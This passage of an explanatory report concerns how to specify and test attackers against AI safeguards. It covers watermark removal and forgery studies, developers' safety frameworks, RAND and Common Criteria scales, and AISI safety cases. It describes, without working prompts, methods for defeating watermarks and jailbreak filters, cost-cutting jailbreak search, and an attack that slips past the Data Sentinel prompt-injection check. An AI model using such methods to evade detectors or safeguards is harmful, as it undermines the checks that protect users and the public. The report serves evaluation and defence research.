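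| KeyedLex | The grammar of the previous sentence | 33% | 53% |

The forgery test allowed a 5% false-alarm rate, so a forger would succeed 5% of the time by luck. "Signal removed" is based on how often the detector scores a watermarked text higher than an ordinary one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. For SynthID-Text, this rate fell from about 100% to 67%, so the detector lost two-thirds of its advantage over guessing.

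All the existing watermarks did badly against paraphrasing, forgery or both. Unigram would look excellent if tested only against paraphrasing, as would KGW-4 if tested only against forgery.

KeyedLex, which Carmona and colleagues designed themselves, ranks first when each watermark is scored on either its resistance to forgery or its resistance to removal, whichever is weaker. It has four secret lists and uses the grammar of each sentence to choose the list for the next one. Paraphrasing changes grammar less than it changes words, and the detector tries all four lists in case the grammar has changed. But the ranking gives forgery and removal equal weight, although the paper describes forgery as the more damaging attack. On a second model, forgers succeeded 56% of the time against KeyedLex and 9% against SynthID-Text, while attackers removed 60% of KeyedLex's signal and 68% of SynthID-Text's.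 A company worried about false accusations would have good reason to prefer SynthID-Text.

The strongest paraphraser had been tuned by its developers against Unigram, and Carmona and colleagues used it unchanged on the other watermarks. An attacker who tuned it against SynthID-Text or KeyedLex might remove more than the reported figures. The 100% removal for SemStamp, however, comes from deleting all the punctuation, which defeats the detector but leaves text that a student could hardly hand in.

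Resistance to forgery can also depend on a small design choice, the number of previous words the watermark uses. Milis and colleagues tested their watermark against attackers who learned it from a collection of texts, without using a detector. These attackers could forge most texts when the watermark depended on the previous two words, but at most 3% when it depended on three.

### Watermarks based on meaning

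SemStamp is one of the watermarks that mark whole sentences. A program turns each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the key selects regions of the space of possible meanings. The model writes several versions of a sentence and keeps one that falls in a selected region. A paraphrase means roughly the same thing, so it should usually stay in the same region.

Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units*, tested this idea with an attack that reverses the procedure. The attacker generates several rewrites of each sentence and keeps the one furthest in meaning from the original, measured by a public program. The rewrites can also split, merge or reorder sentences. An attack succeeds only if the detector misses the text and the text scores at least 90% for keeping the original content.

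At a 5% false-alarm rate, the attack succeeded on 33% to 48% of texts, depending on which of four existing watermarks was used. Ready-made paraphrasers always did worse. Of the existing watermarks, SAMark was the most resistant to Dipper, a well-known paraphraser. Dipper succeeded on 18.7% of texts watermarked with SAMark, while the new attack succeeded on 32.6%.

The paper also proposes a stronger watermark, k-SwordStamp, which uses the same selected regions throughout a text and marks units shorter than a sentence. The best attack without the key succeeded 10.8% of the time, even though the attacker knew the design and adapted to it. An attacker with the detector and the key succeeded 39.7% of the time. This attacker's rewrites got past the detector in 85.4% of cases, but fewer than half of those kept enough of the content.

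The 10.8% applies to an attacker whose own models are weaker than the one that wrote the text. The paper assumes this because an attacker with an equally good model could use it to write unmarked text. The assumption is reasonable for measuring a watermark's strength, but it leaves out this easy way to avoid the watermark.

### An older image watermark

Image watermarks show even more clearly how a ranking can depend on the attacker's access to the detector. In *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, Gesny and Giboulot (2026) compared Broken Arrows, a 2008 design, with two recent neural-network designs, Videoseal and TrustMark. They adjusted all three to change an image by the same amount and set the detectors to give one false alarm per million images. They tried to remove the watermarks from 200 photographs.

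They measured the damage an attack did to the image in decibels. A higher number means less damage, and a drop of 10 means the average squared change in pixel values is ten times as large. An attacker with no access to a detector had to damage the image heavily, to 30 decibels or less, whichever watermark it had. Videoseal did slightly better than the other watermarks in this test.

With full access, however, the attacker could remove the modern watermarks with changes close to the smallest that an image file can record. These measured about 60 decibels, on a scale where higher figures mean smaller changes. Removing Broken Arrows every time took a hundred times as much change, about 40 decibels, even though the attacker also had its secret key. The modern detectors have no separate key, so publishing one leaves nothing secret.

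Yes-or-no answers also helped the attacker far more here than in the study by Milis and colleagues. With 2,000 queries per image, an attacker could remove the modern watermarks with about a thirtieth of the change that Broken Arrows required. The image attack used the answers to decide in which direction to change the image as well as when to stop. The comparison with text isn't exact, since an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount but has to replace a whole word. Even so, the image results show that yes-or-no answers aren't harmless in general.

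When the attacker had no detector but used another program as a guide, Broken Arrows was the most secure design against light changes but did worse than Videoseal against heavier ones. Gesny and Giboulot left out cropping and rotation, and their comparison ignored the modern designs' ability to carry long messages.

### SynthID-Text and the watermarks now in use

Google DeepMind published the SynthID-Text watermark in 2024. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson traces it to the Gumbel-max scheme, which he proposed at OpenAI in 2022. Like that scheme, it changes only the source of the randomness the model uses to choose between words. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind tried SynthID-Text on part of the live traffic to its Gemini chatbot and found no significant difference in users' ratings. Anthropic's watermark for new Claude models is a version of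 SynthID-Text.

The published evidence on SynthID-Text fits the general pattern for watermarks that depend on the previous few words. In tests by Carmona and colleagues, the detector caught every unedited watermarked text at a 1% false-alarm rate. Forgers did little better than chance, but paraphrasing removed about two-thirds of the signal. The tests used the public version on two small models, so the companies' own versions may perform differently.

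Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. It says that detection works poorly on short passages, and that there is little to detect where the model has no real choice of words, as in much computer code. Anthropic plans to offer outsiders a way to check texts. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes a more cautious plan, in which researchers get access to the detector first. The results on detector access suggest that both companies should give plain yes-or-no answers and limit the number of queries.

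Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that in OpenAI's tests, its detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-alarm rate of 1%. Changing a quarter of the words reduced this to 17%. An attacker can make such changes without the key, the detector or any knowledge of the design.

Suppose a university checks 10,000 short answers that students wrote themselves and 500 that they copied from ChatGPT. If the students left the copied text unchanged, the detector would find about 400 of the 500 and wrongly flag about 100 of the 10,000. If they changed a quarter of the words, it would find about 85, fewer than the false alarms.

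A company can therefore reasonably claim that its watermark catches most long passages that people copy unchanged. It may also be able to claim that the mark is hard to forge from scratch, provided it keeps the key secret and doesn't reveal detailed scores. These studies don't support the claim that a watermark will catch text from someone trying to remove it, since ordinary rephrasing removed the marks in most of the tests by Milis and colleagues.

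The absence of a mark does not show that a person wrote the text. Even a genuine mark does not rule out that the text is based on a person's own work. The Next Web (2026) notes that a writer who asks Claude to translate or summarise their own work will get back marked text, because Claude chooses every word of it.

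## How safety frameworks and security standards describe attackers

Studies of watermarks usually describe an attacker by what the attacker can use, such as the key, the detector or a practice copy of the algorithm. AI companies' safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they will test for and limit severe risks, more often describe who the attacker is, such as a novice, an expert, a terrorist or a well-funded team.

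A test needs both kinds of description. The person determines which help would be dangerous, since an explanation of basic laboratory technique may be useful to a novice and worthless to a virologist. But a tester can't work out from the word "novice" which attacks to run. Suppose a company claims that its safeguards stop a novice with a biology degree. If the company hosts the model, the novice can ask questions, copy jailbreaks from a forum and keep trying until the company closes the account. If the weights are public, the same novice has a far stronger attack available, which is to download a version that somebody more skilled has already retrained to stop refusing.

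The tester therefore needs a rule for translating the description of an attacker into a specific attack. For the hosted model, the rule might be that a novice gets every published jailbreak and 500 messages but can't see the filters' scores. Without such a rule, two teams could agree on how to describe the novice and still run attacks of very different strength. With one, other people can dispute the rule or check whether the testers followed it.

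### The people in developers' frameworks

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' frameworks as of 21 April 2026. The survey covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table gives some of these descriptions. For Anthropic, it uses a newer version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July.

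| Developer | Weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "a non-subject matter expert" | A "moderately skilled actor", for example with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations |
| Anthropic | People with "basic technical backgrounds"; a "well-resourced team" | None |
| Google DeepMind | "low to medium resourced actors" | "well-resourced state actors" |
| Magic | A non-expert or an expert | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of compute |
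| Meta | Low-, moderate- and high-skilled actors, some in well-resourced groups | None directly, but a comparison with work that takes expert teams a month or more |
| Microsoft | Someone with a STEM education; an expert with a PhD-level education | Low-skilled, low-to-medium-skilled and expert actors |
| OpenAI | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background; an expert | "unilateral actors"; "professional hackers" |

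The frameworks of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe an attacker in either area. Zhang adds that major developers of open models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly published nothing of this kind, even though they can't withdraw a model after release.

Many of these labels rank people without defining the boundaries between ranks. Zhang asks what separates medium skill from low skill, and whether a test should give the attacker 5 attempts or 100. The number of attempts can decide whether a safeguard passes, but a phrase like "low-skilled actor" doesn't specify it.

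The framework of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, also lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning and the use of tools as parts of an attack. Elsewhere it mentions someone with only introductory biology experience. A tester would still need to know whether that person can fine-tune a model, or has help from someone who can.

Safety frameworks are vague about more than attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable conditions. The scores reflect what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

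### A specific attacker in Magic's policy

Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, specified a skill level, a deadline and a budget for the hypothetical cyber attacker in its 2024 policy. The policy addresses the point at which this attacker would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

When an attacker's budget is given in dollars, readers can tell whether a test was too small, which they can't do for a "moderately skilled actor". Timm and colleagues estimated that finding a universal jailbreak of either of the two best-defended models by random search would cost more than $14,200. Magic's attacker could spend about 70 times that much, so a failed search costing about $14,200 is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop them.

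Magic doesn't specify whether the attacker has the weights or knows how the safeguards work, and it gives no figure for "substantial chance". It wrote the description to define when a model becomes dangerous, so the attacker might spend the $1 million on running the model rather than on getting past its safeguards.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's current documents

Anthropic's descriptions of attackers have become more specific. Zhang found that the April version of its policy mentioned "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" in the section on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) revised that threshold in May to match the threat more closely. The July policy refers to a well-resourced team, and a footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top international universities.

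The policy recommends making a strong case that attackers with basic technical backgrounds can't reliably and sustainably defeat the safeguards with jailbreaks, but it doesn't specify how many attempts or hours of attack the safeguards should withstand. Anthropic itself plans to keep its filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. Comparing one defence with another is only meaningful if both face the same attacks, including new ones.

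Two passages about more advanced AI, capable of automating research, come closer to describing an attack. In one, Anthropic plans to improve its internal testing until it is better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. The company can check whether it meets this demanding standard, but the comparison leaves out attackers who would not report jailbreaks for a bounty, such as a hostile government's team. In the other, it recommends that developers consider malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive. Such a person would resemble the informed attacker in speech research. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it on its own.

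OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, but leaves "expert" undefined. Its cyber thresholds describe the model and the target instead of a person. At the highest level, Critical, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. That makes sense as a measure of capability, because the user's skill matters less when the model does the work. But safeguards still have to stop a user who asks the model to do this, and a tester needs to know how hard that user will try.

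According to Zhang, OpenAI wants its tests to approximate the upper end of what attackers are likely to get out of a model, given their expected access. This partly specifies how to turn a description of an attacker into a test attack, but the result depends on which attackers OpenAI expects. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, criticizes the sections on safeguards for generally not specifying the required level of assurance.

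The framework had no safeguard standard for Critical models and required OpenAI to halt development until the company had written one. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching these thresholds. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

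In May 2026, OpenAI also published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new laws. It may define catastrophic risk differently from the *Preparedness Framework*, so anyone comparing OpenAI's claims with another company's has to check which document each claim comes from.

### RAND's five levels

The research organisation RAND has a more detailed scale for people who might steal a model's weights. Zhang summarises its five levels of operational capacity:

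1. Amateurs.
2. Professionals who take an opportunity when they see one.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions.
5. The top-priority operations of the most capable institutions.

RAND defines each level of attacker by the number of people and their skills, equipment, money and time. At the second level, the attacker is one person proficient in information security, with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment. A security team can plan much more easily with these details than with only the label "opportunistic attacker".

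Developers also use this scale. Google DeepMind argues in its framework that the people who would gain most from help with weapons are unlikely to be as capable of stealing weights as a level-three group. For some of its higher thresholds, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, which corresponds to the fourth level. It adds that the requirement depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are not subject to credible safety rules. The attacker a developer must withstand could therefore change when another country or company accepts such rules.

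RAND's levels are about theft, but they also affect how to test for misuse. If a company's security can stop a level-three attacker but not a level-four one, testers should assume that the level-four attacker has the weights and can retrain the model. Safeguards that work only on a hosted model would then offer no protection against that attacker, however well they resist jailbreaks.

### Attack potential in the Common Criteria

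Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of IT products, evaluators rate an attack by scoring it on five factors and adding up the points.

| Factor | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day: 0 | More than six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Critical secrets: 11 |
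| Opportunity | Unlimited access: 0 | Difficult access: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Several custom-made types: 9 |

An attack that totals 9 points or fewer requires only "basic" attack potential. The higher bands are "enhanced-basic" (10 to 13), "moderate" (14 to 19), "high" (20 to 24) and "beyond high" (25 or more).

The standard's evaluation manual gives the example of a computer terminal with a numerical password. The password must have at least four digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 4567, which leaves 5,026 four-digit passwords. An attacker who can try one a minute needs an average of 2,513 minutes, or about 42 hours. A time between a day and a week scores 1 point. The other factors add no points, because a layman with public knowledge, ordinary equipment and free access to the terminal could carry out the attack. The total of 1 is near the bottom of the lowest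 band.

The same arithmetic gives AI safeguards a low rating. The AI Security Institute's expert needed a little over seven hours to jailbreak the better-defended of two models for biological misuse. If the expert used public knowledge and ordinary equipment and had unlimited access, the attack would score 6 points, all for expertise, which is still "basic". If the attack had also depended on sensitive information about the safeguards, worth 7 points, the total would be 13, or "enhanced-basic".

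The comparison is rough because the scale wasn't designed for chatbots. Any attack that takes less than a day scores zero for time, so the seven-hour jailbreak gets the same time score as the ten-minute one on the older model. Very different attackers can also get the same total. A layman who works for three months scores 10, and so does an expert who needs specialised equipment but finishes within a day. A locked account might stop the layman without affecting the expert, so testers should report the separate scores as well as the total.

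### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang proposes describing attackers to AI by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The table gives the lowest and highest.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Writes prompts in an existing interface | Makes breakthroughs in what models can do |
| Prior domain knowledge | Has no relevant knowledge | Has an intuitive mastery of the field |
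| Organisational capacity | Works alone or in a very small cluster | Belongs to an institution of 100 people or more |
| Operational infrastructure | Uses publicly available resources | Runs large, permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity | Has less than $1,000 | Has more than $10 million |
| Time horizon | Acts within a day | Works for more than six months |

Zhang based the financial tiers on what past attackers spent. Of 40 terrorist plots in western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in today's money, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme.

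These figures suit the total cost of an attack better than the cost of defeating a safeguard. FAR.AI's average costs of $58 and $278 for a universal jailbreak are both well inside the lowest tier. A tester comparing safeguards would need to divide that tier more finely.

The evidence for the time tiers is weaker. Zhang combines the planning times of 272 terrorism cases with data on how long hackers stayed in a network before somebody noticed them. Zhang acknowledges that the hacking data mostly leaves out preparation time. The tiers are reasonable as labels, but they don't show how long attackers who use AI are likely to take.

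Separating attackers' attributes makes it easier to see where AI would help them. Zhang compares a radicalised graduate student in microbiology with a five-person criminal gang. The student knows the science and has several months but little money. The gang has more money and technical skill, but knows less about its target and wants quick results. The student may need help with planning and the gang with research, a difference that calling both "moderately capable" would hide.

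Zhang's own examples show how easily a tester could misapply the tiers. Zhang describes the student as having minimal experience of AI beyond basic consumer products, which fits the lowest technical tier, but the student's profile uses the second tier, which is for people who run and control their own models. A tester who followed the description would send prompts to a chatbot, while one who followed the tier would also run an open model without filters.

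Zhang suggests matching the test to the attacker's profile. For the lowest technical tier, testers might try only prompt-based jailbreaks, while for experts they might also retrain the model and optimise prompts systematically. If the attacker already knows part of the science, testers can supply that part so that the model isn't marked down for steps where the attacker needs no help. Tests for an organised group should allow several sessions and a division of labour.

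The six attributes don't cover how much the attacker knows about the defence. "Prior domain knowledge" means knowledge of biology or hacking, and an expert virologist may not know how a chatbot's filters work. The attributes also don't record what access the attacker has to the model. This matters less for Zhang's main concern, open models, because anyone can download the weights. For hosted models, the definitions of the four speech attackers cover what the attacker knows about the defence, but not the attacker's skills, money or motives.

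### Choosing the attacker before the test

Zhang wants developers to fix the attacker's profile before they see any results, much as medical researchers and economists publish their analysis plans before a trial. Suppose a company's safeguards withstand 100 attempts and fail after 1,000. If the company had specified beforehand an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts, it would have to report the failure and could not decide afterwards that 100 was the realistic number.

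A shared format would also make results easier to compare. Zhang gives the example of ratings of companies' environmental and social performance, where six agencies' scores correlated at only 0.38 to 0.71, partly because the agencies measured different things. Zhang proposes that developers put attacker profiles in their safety frameworks and, when they release a model, describe how each test matched the profiles. An outside body would check both and keep a public register, with dangerous details removed.

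An attacker with a fixed profile can still adapt if the profile limits resources and access but leaves the method open. Profiles can go out of date. If somebody publishes a new jailbreaking program halfway through a test, the testers should add an attacker who has it and report the results for both attackers.

### AISI's five steps and example safety case

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published advice on testing the safeguards that are meant to prevent misuse. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps:

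1. State what the safeguards must achieve.
2. List the safeguards, including any that control who can use the system and any that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, some of it from outside testers.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explain why.

In the first step, AISI says it is valuable for developers to also state which attackers they have in mind and any assumptions they are making. This should affect the third step, where AISI accepts several kinds of evidence, from expert attacks to static tests on existing datasets, because a static test is weak evidence that a mitigation would stop a funded team. If a developer leaves the attacker out of the first step, no one can judge in the fifth whether its evidence is sufficient.

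AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the example, a hypothetical developer pays people to attack its safeguards and estimates how much effort a malicious user would need to get past them. If testing everything together is impractical, the developer tests the parts separately and combines the results. It then uses the estimate in an "uplift model" to calculate how much the extra effort would discourage real misuse.

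The calculation needs assumptions about people that an attack on the safeguards can't provide. Suppose experts take seven hours to find a jailbreak, and 1,000 novices a year want one. If a novice would need 70 hours and only 2% would persist that long, 20 get through. If novices can find half the method online, they might need only 14 hours, and perhaps 20% would persist, so 200 get through even though the experts' result is the same. If someone posts a complete jailbreak, nearly all 1,000 could succeed until the developer blocks it.

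In AISI's example, the developer deals with this last problem by continuing to estimate the risk after release, for instance through a bounty programme for jailbreaks. If the risk rises too far, the developer strengthens the safeguards or changes how it offers the model. Only the developer of a hosted model can do this, so the developer of an open model would have to allow for later jailbreaks before releasing it.

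### Legal requirements in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. As Stelling and colleagues explain, developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets certain criteria.

The code's chapter on safety and security requires developers to specify which attackers their security measures are meant to stop, including outside groups and insiders. For misuse, it requires safeguards robust enough to withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning. It also expects evaluations to match what realistic misusers could get out of a model. This ties the attack used in testing to the kind of attacker expected, but the code has no common scale for rating either. Two companies could both follow it while testing against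 attackers with very different resources.

California's law requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. If a company promised to withstand 1,000 attempts by an attacker with a published set of jailbreaks, a failure within those attempts would clearly break the promise. If it promised only to withstand "low-skilled actors", it could argue after a failure that the attacker had been more skilled. The law may therefore give companies a reason to keep their descriptions of attackers vague, unless regulators insist on specific ones.

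## Which attacker a safety claim should be tested against

Even if regulators made every company describe its attackers precisely, someone would still have to decide which attacker to test against. Kerckhoffs's principle suggests testing against an attacker who knows everything about the defence except a replaceable secret. There are reasons to doubt that every AI mitigation should have to pass such a demanding test.

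### The argument for an attacker who knows the design

The argument has four premises:

1. A claim that a mitigation works is about people who are trying to defeat it.
2. Some of those people will eventually learn how it works.
3. Once they do, any protection that depended on their ignorance is gone.
4. A short secret is an exception, because the developer can replace it after a leak.

A tester should therefore tell the attacker everything about the design and withhold only the replaceable secret. In speech research, this is the semi-informed attacker, who has the anonymiser but doesn't know which target voice it used.

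The first premise is true of most safety claims, but not all. A university may only want to know how often a watermark catches students who paste in AI text without changing it. Those students aren't trying to defeat the watermark, so a static test is fair. It stops being fair if the developer claims that the watermark catches AI text in general, without specifying that the text must be unedited.

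The second premise is a prediction, and it is more likely to hold for some mitigations than for others. Anyone who downloads a model can study it for as long as they like, while a company that hosts its model may be able to hide the details of its filters for years. But attackers can sometimes succeed without those details. Nasr and colleagues ran an automated search against MELON, a defence that relies on a hidden check, and it succeeded about three-quarters of the time with no description of the defence.

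The third premise is true by definition, since it covers only the protection that depends on ignorance. Measuring that protection requires a test with an attacker who knows the design and fully exploits it. *Anonymizing Speech* describes an anonymiser that stretches or compresses the timing of a recording. The verification software's equal error rate was about 44% for both the ignorant and the lazy-informed attacker, but 16% for the semi-informed one. The lazy-informed and semi-informed attackers both have the anonymiser, but the semi-informed one also knows some of its settings and retrains the verification software on anonymised speech. A tester who stopped at the lazy-informed attacker would have reported nearly complete protection.

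On the fourth premise, a good secret doesn't guarantee a good defence. Data Sentinel, another defence with a hidden check, prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring a piece of untrusted text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably hijacked it. Nasr and colleagues got past this check every time, and the example they print redefines the user's task subtly enough to pass the check without using the secret word. Withholding the secret from the attacker is still the right way to test such a defence, because an attack that succeeds without it shows that the design itself is weak.

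### Secrecy as one layer of defence

Hiding a design makes an attack harder, because the attacker first has to find out how the system works. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) accept this in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, but they object to secrecy as the main protection because it gives the owner a false sense of security. They also argue that secrecy weakens systems indirectly, partly by discouraging outsiders from finding and reporting flaws. They don't think developers have to publish every detail.

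Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, use game theory to study who finds a flaw first. In their model, hackers choose between examining an open system, examining a closed one and doing nothing. Good hackers report the flaws they find so that the owner can fix them, while bad hackers exploit or sell them. If several hackers examine the same system, the chance that hacker i finds the flaw first is

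P(i) = w(sᵢ) / Σ w(sⱼ)

where s is a hacker's skill, w is a function that increases with skill, and the sum covers everyone examining the system.

Closed systems cost more to examine, and bad hackers tend to gain more from a flaw. If examining a closed system takes $3,000 worth of time, a researcher who hopes for a $2,000 reward won't examine it, but a criminal who expects $50,000 will. Bad hackers therefore make up a larger share of those who examine a closed system. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, bad hackers are more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no hacker would do better by changing plans.

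The number of hackers matters because a closed system might be safe only because nobody examines it. In the model, if five hackers examine a system on average, the chance that none do is below 0.7%. Popular chatbots attract far more attention than that. The contest run by Nasr and colleagues alone had more than 500 participants.

The proof has other conditions that fit AI less well. It assumes that some good hackers can examine an open system at no cost, whereas searching for jailbreaks usually costs money. It also counts a flaw as harmless if a good hacker finds it first, because the owner can then fix it, but the developer of an open-weight model can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. For a hosted chatbot, though, the result supports inviting outsiders to look for flaws. The proof's definition of "open" includes paying researchers for reports and promising not to sue them,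 so a company could get many of the benefits of openness without publishing its filters' settings.

A company can also tell its testers things that it doesn't tell the public. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of every defence in the system. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), the full version of the safety case that the AI Security Institute summarised, similarly gives testers at least as much information about the safeguards as a novice attacker would have. The worry that publicity helps attackers is therefore no reason to test against an uninformed attacker.

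Researchers may have reason to withhold attacks that succeed. Security researchers usually tell the developer first and publish after a delay, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Timm and colleagues showed their complete report on jailbreaks to AI companies before releasing a public version without the operational details. Governments, safety institutes, developers and established researchers can request the complete report. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse their attack software, but think it would be more dangerous to leave developers relying on defences that only appear to work.

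Both approaches are reasonable for hosted models. Delay is less useful for an open model, because there may be no fix to wait for. In either case, a developer can publish the attacker's knowledge, access, budget and success rate without including any working prompts.

### Patches and bans

Most people who attack a hosted model don't know its full design, and they have to work against a company that closes accounts and fixes weaknesses. In speech research, *Anonymizing Speech* similarly calls the semi-informed attacker the most realistic one. The informed attacker knows the target voice of every recording, which the paper considers impractical.

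That is a good reason not to rank anonymisers by the informed attacker's results, but it doesn't affect the argument above, where the attacker isn't given the target voice. Designers can still use the informed attacker to find faults.

The point about patches and bans is stronger because both are part of the defence. A test that uses a frozen copy of a chatbot and unlimited accounts leaves them out. Clymer and colleagues include them by converting them into time. Their testers keep their accounts but learn when they would have lost them. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the company's identity checks, and each ban adds that time to the tester's score. If a tester needs ten hours to find a jailbreak and would have lost four accounts on the way, each taking six hours to replace, the score is 34 hours. Experts then adjust the score for methods that testers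 can't legally try.

The hypothetical developer also retrains its model and filters every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has discovered. During the test, it does so after every three successful requests if that comes sooner. Testers can give the attacker full knowledge of this system and still test a changing defence realistically.

A company can only patch jailbreaks it finds out about, and a patch may stop a particular prompt without stopping the technique behind it. Timm and colleagues expected companies to have blocked widely shared prompts, so they wrote new versions that used the same techniques. The company also has to respond in time. Clymer and colleagues give their developer a month to respond to rising risk. In a simulation with example settings, the risk passed the acceptable level three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. They point out that a month would be too slow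 if an attacker could cause serious harm within days.

### Claims about cost

A defence can be useful even if a determined attacker can break it, because many attackers will give up before they succeed. Nasr and colleagues ignore the cost of an attack, which is the right way to test a claim that a defence is secure. If the claim is about which attackers the defence will stop, the right test is to put a price on breaking each model, as Timm and colleagues do.

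Clymer and colleagues show how extra effort could reduce harm. A novice makes Q requests a day to a model without safeguards, so r requests take r/Q days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, then

p(with safeguards, after r/Q + E(r) days) = p(without safeguards, after r/Q days)

where p is the novice's chance of success. The safeguards don't change what the novice can eventually achieve, only how long it takes. If someone needs 100 requests and makes five a day, the project takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 30 days, it takes 50. Suppose 60% of novices would persist for 20 days but only 10% for 50. The safeguards would then stop five-sixths of those who would otherwise have finished.

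These estimates depend on who the attacker is. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A random search against the two best-defended models is likely to cost at least $14,200. Some of these novices could afford more than that, so the figure alone doesn't show that the cost would deter them.

The price also depends on how the attacker searches for a jailbreak. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, first trying each candidate jailbreak on three requests and dropping the candidates that do badly cuts the median estimate across five areas of harm from $3,300 to $285. Testers should therefore base a cost claim on the cheapest method they found and report that method. They should also date the claim, because the price falls to almost nothing once someone posts a working jailbreak.

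Timm and colleagues add that an attacker who can't break one model may try another. They found that the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold between models. If a less protected model can help the attacker just as much, making the first one expensive to break protects its developer's reputation more than the public. The developer can still truthfully claim that its own model is expensive to break, but to claim that it has made an attack less likely, it has to consider what else the attacker could use.

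### Attacks that are too strong

A strong enough attack can make a good defence appear to fail, as happens when soft tokens supply the answer themselves. Evaluators can detect this by running the same attack on a model that never had the knowledge and checking whether it also gives the answer.

In other cases the attack defeats the safeguards, but the attacker gains little. In June 2026, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, apparently obtaining information useful for cyberattacks. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off all public access. Dozens of security practitioners criticised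 the decision in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, saying that the reported jailbreaks did not show any unique hacking ability.

If the practitioners were right, the jailbreak was good evidence about the safeguards but poor evidence about the danger. A test could assess the danger separately by comparing the jailbroken answers with what the attacker could get from other models or a search engine. Clymer and colleagues make a similar comparison by subtracting the risk that would exist without the AI system. They also warn that tests with too many cautious assumptions may be "crying wolf" and burden companies needlessly.

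This is a reason to add comparisons, not to use a weaker attacker. A developer who learns that experts can break its safeguards can still decide that the consequences are minor, but testing only against novices gives it no basis for that decision.

A safety claim should still be tested against an attacker who knows the design, but the test has to include whatever the developer does in response to attacks. Results against weaker attackers should count too, because those attackers are more common and cost stops some of them.

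### Three ways to report the same results

Suppose a company is choosing between three chatbot filters. The table gives invented attack success rates for four attackers. Each attacker can do everything that the attackers to its left can do.

| Filter | Copies public jailbreaks | Runs a generic attack program | Knows the design and practises on a copy | Also knows the filter's exact settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
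| A | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| B | 2% | 5% | 45% | 95% |
| C | 10% | 12% | 15% | 90% |

If the testers publish only the worst case, filter A looks best, with 60%, and a homework-help service would choose it. But nearly all of the service's attackers are pupils who copy prompts from a forum, and they would succeed 30% of the time against filter A, compared with 2% against filter B.

If the testers publish results only for the attacker they think most realistic, the result depends on their judgement. Suppose they pick the person with a generic attack program, who succeeds least often against filter B, at 5%. A company whose model could help someone make a chemical weapon would then choose B. The few attackers who prepare properly would succeed 45% of the time, compared with 15% against filter C.

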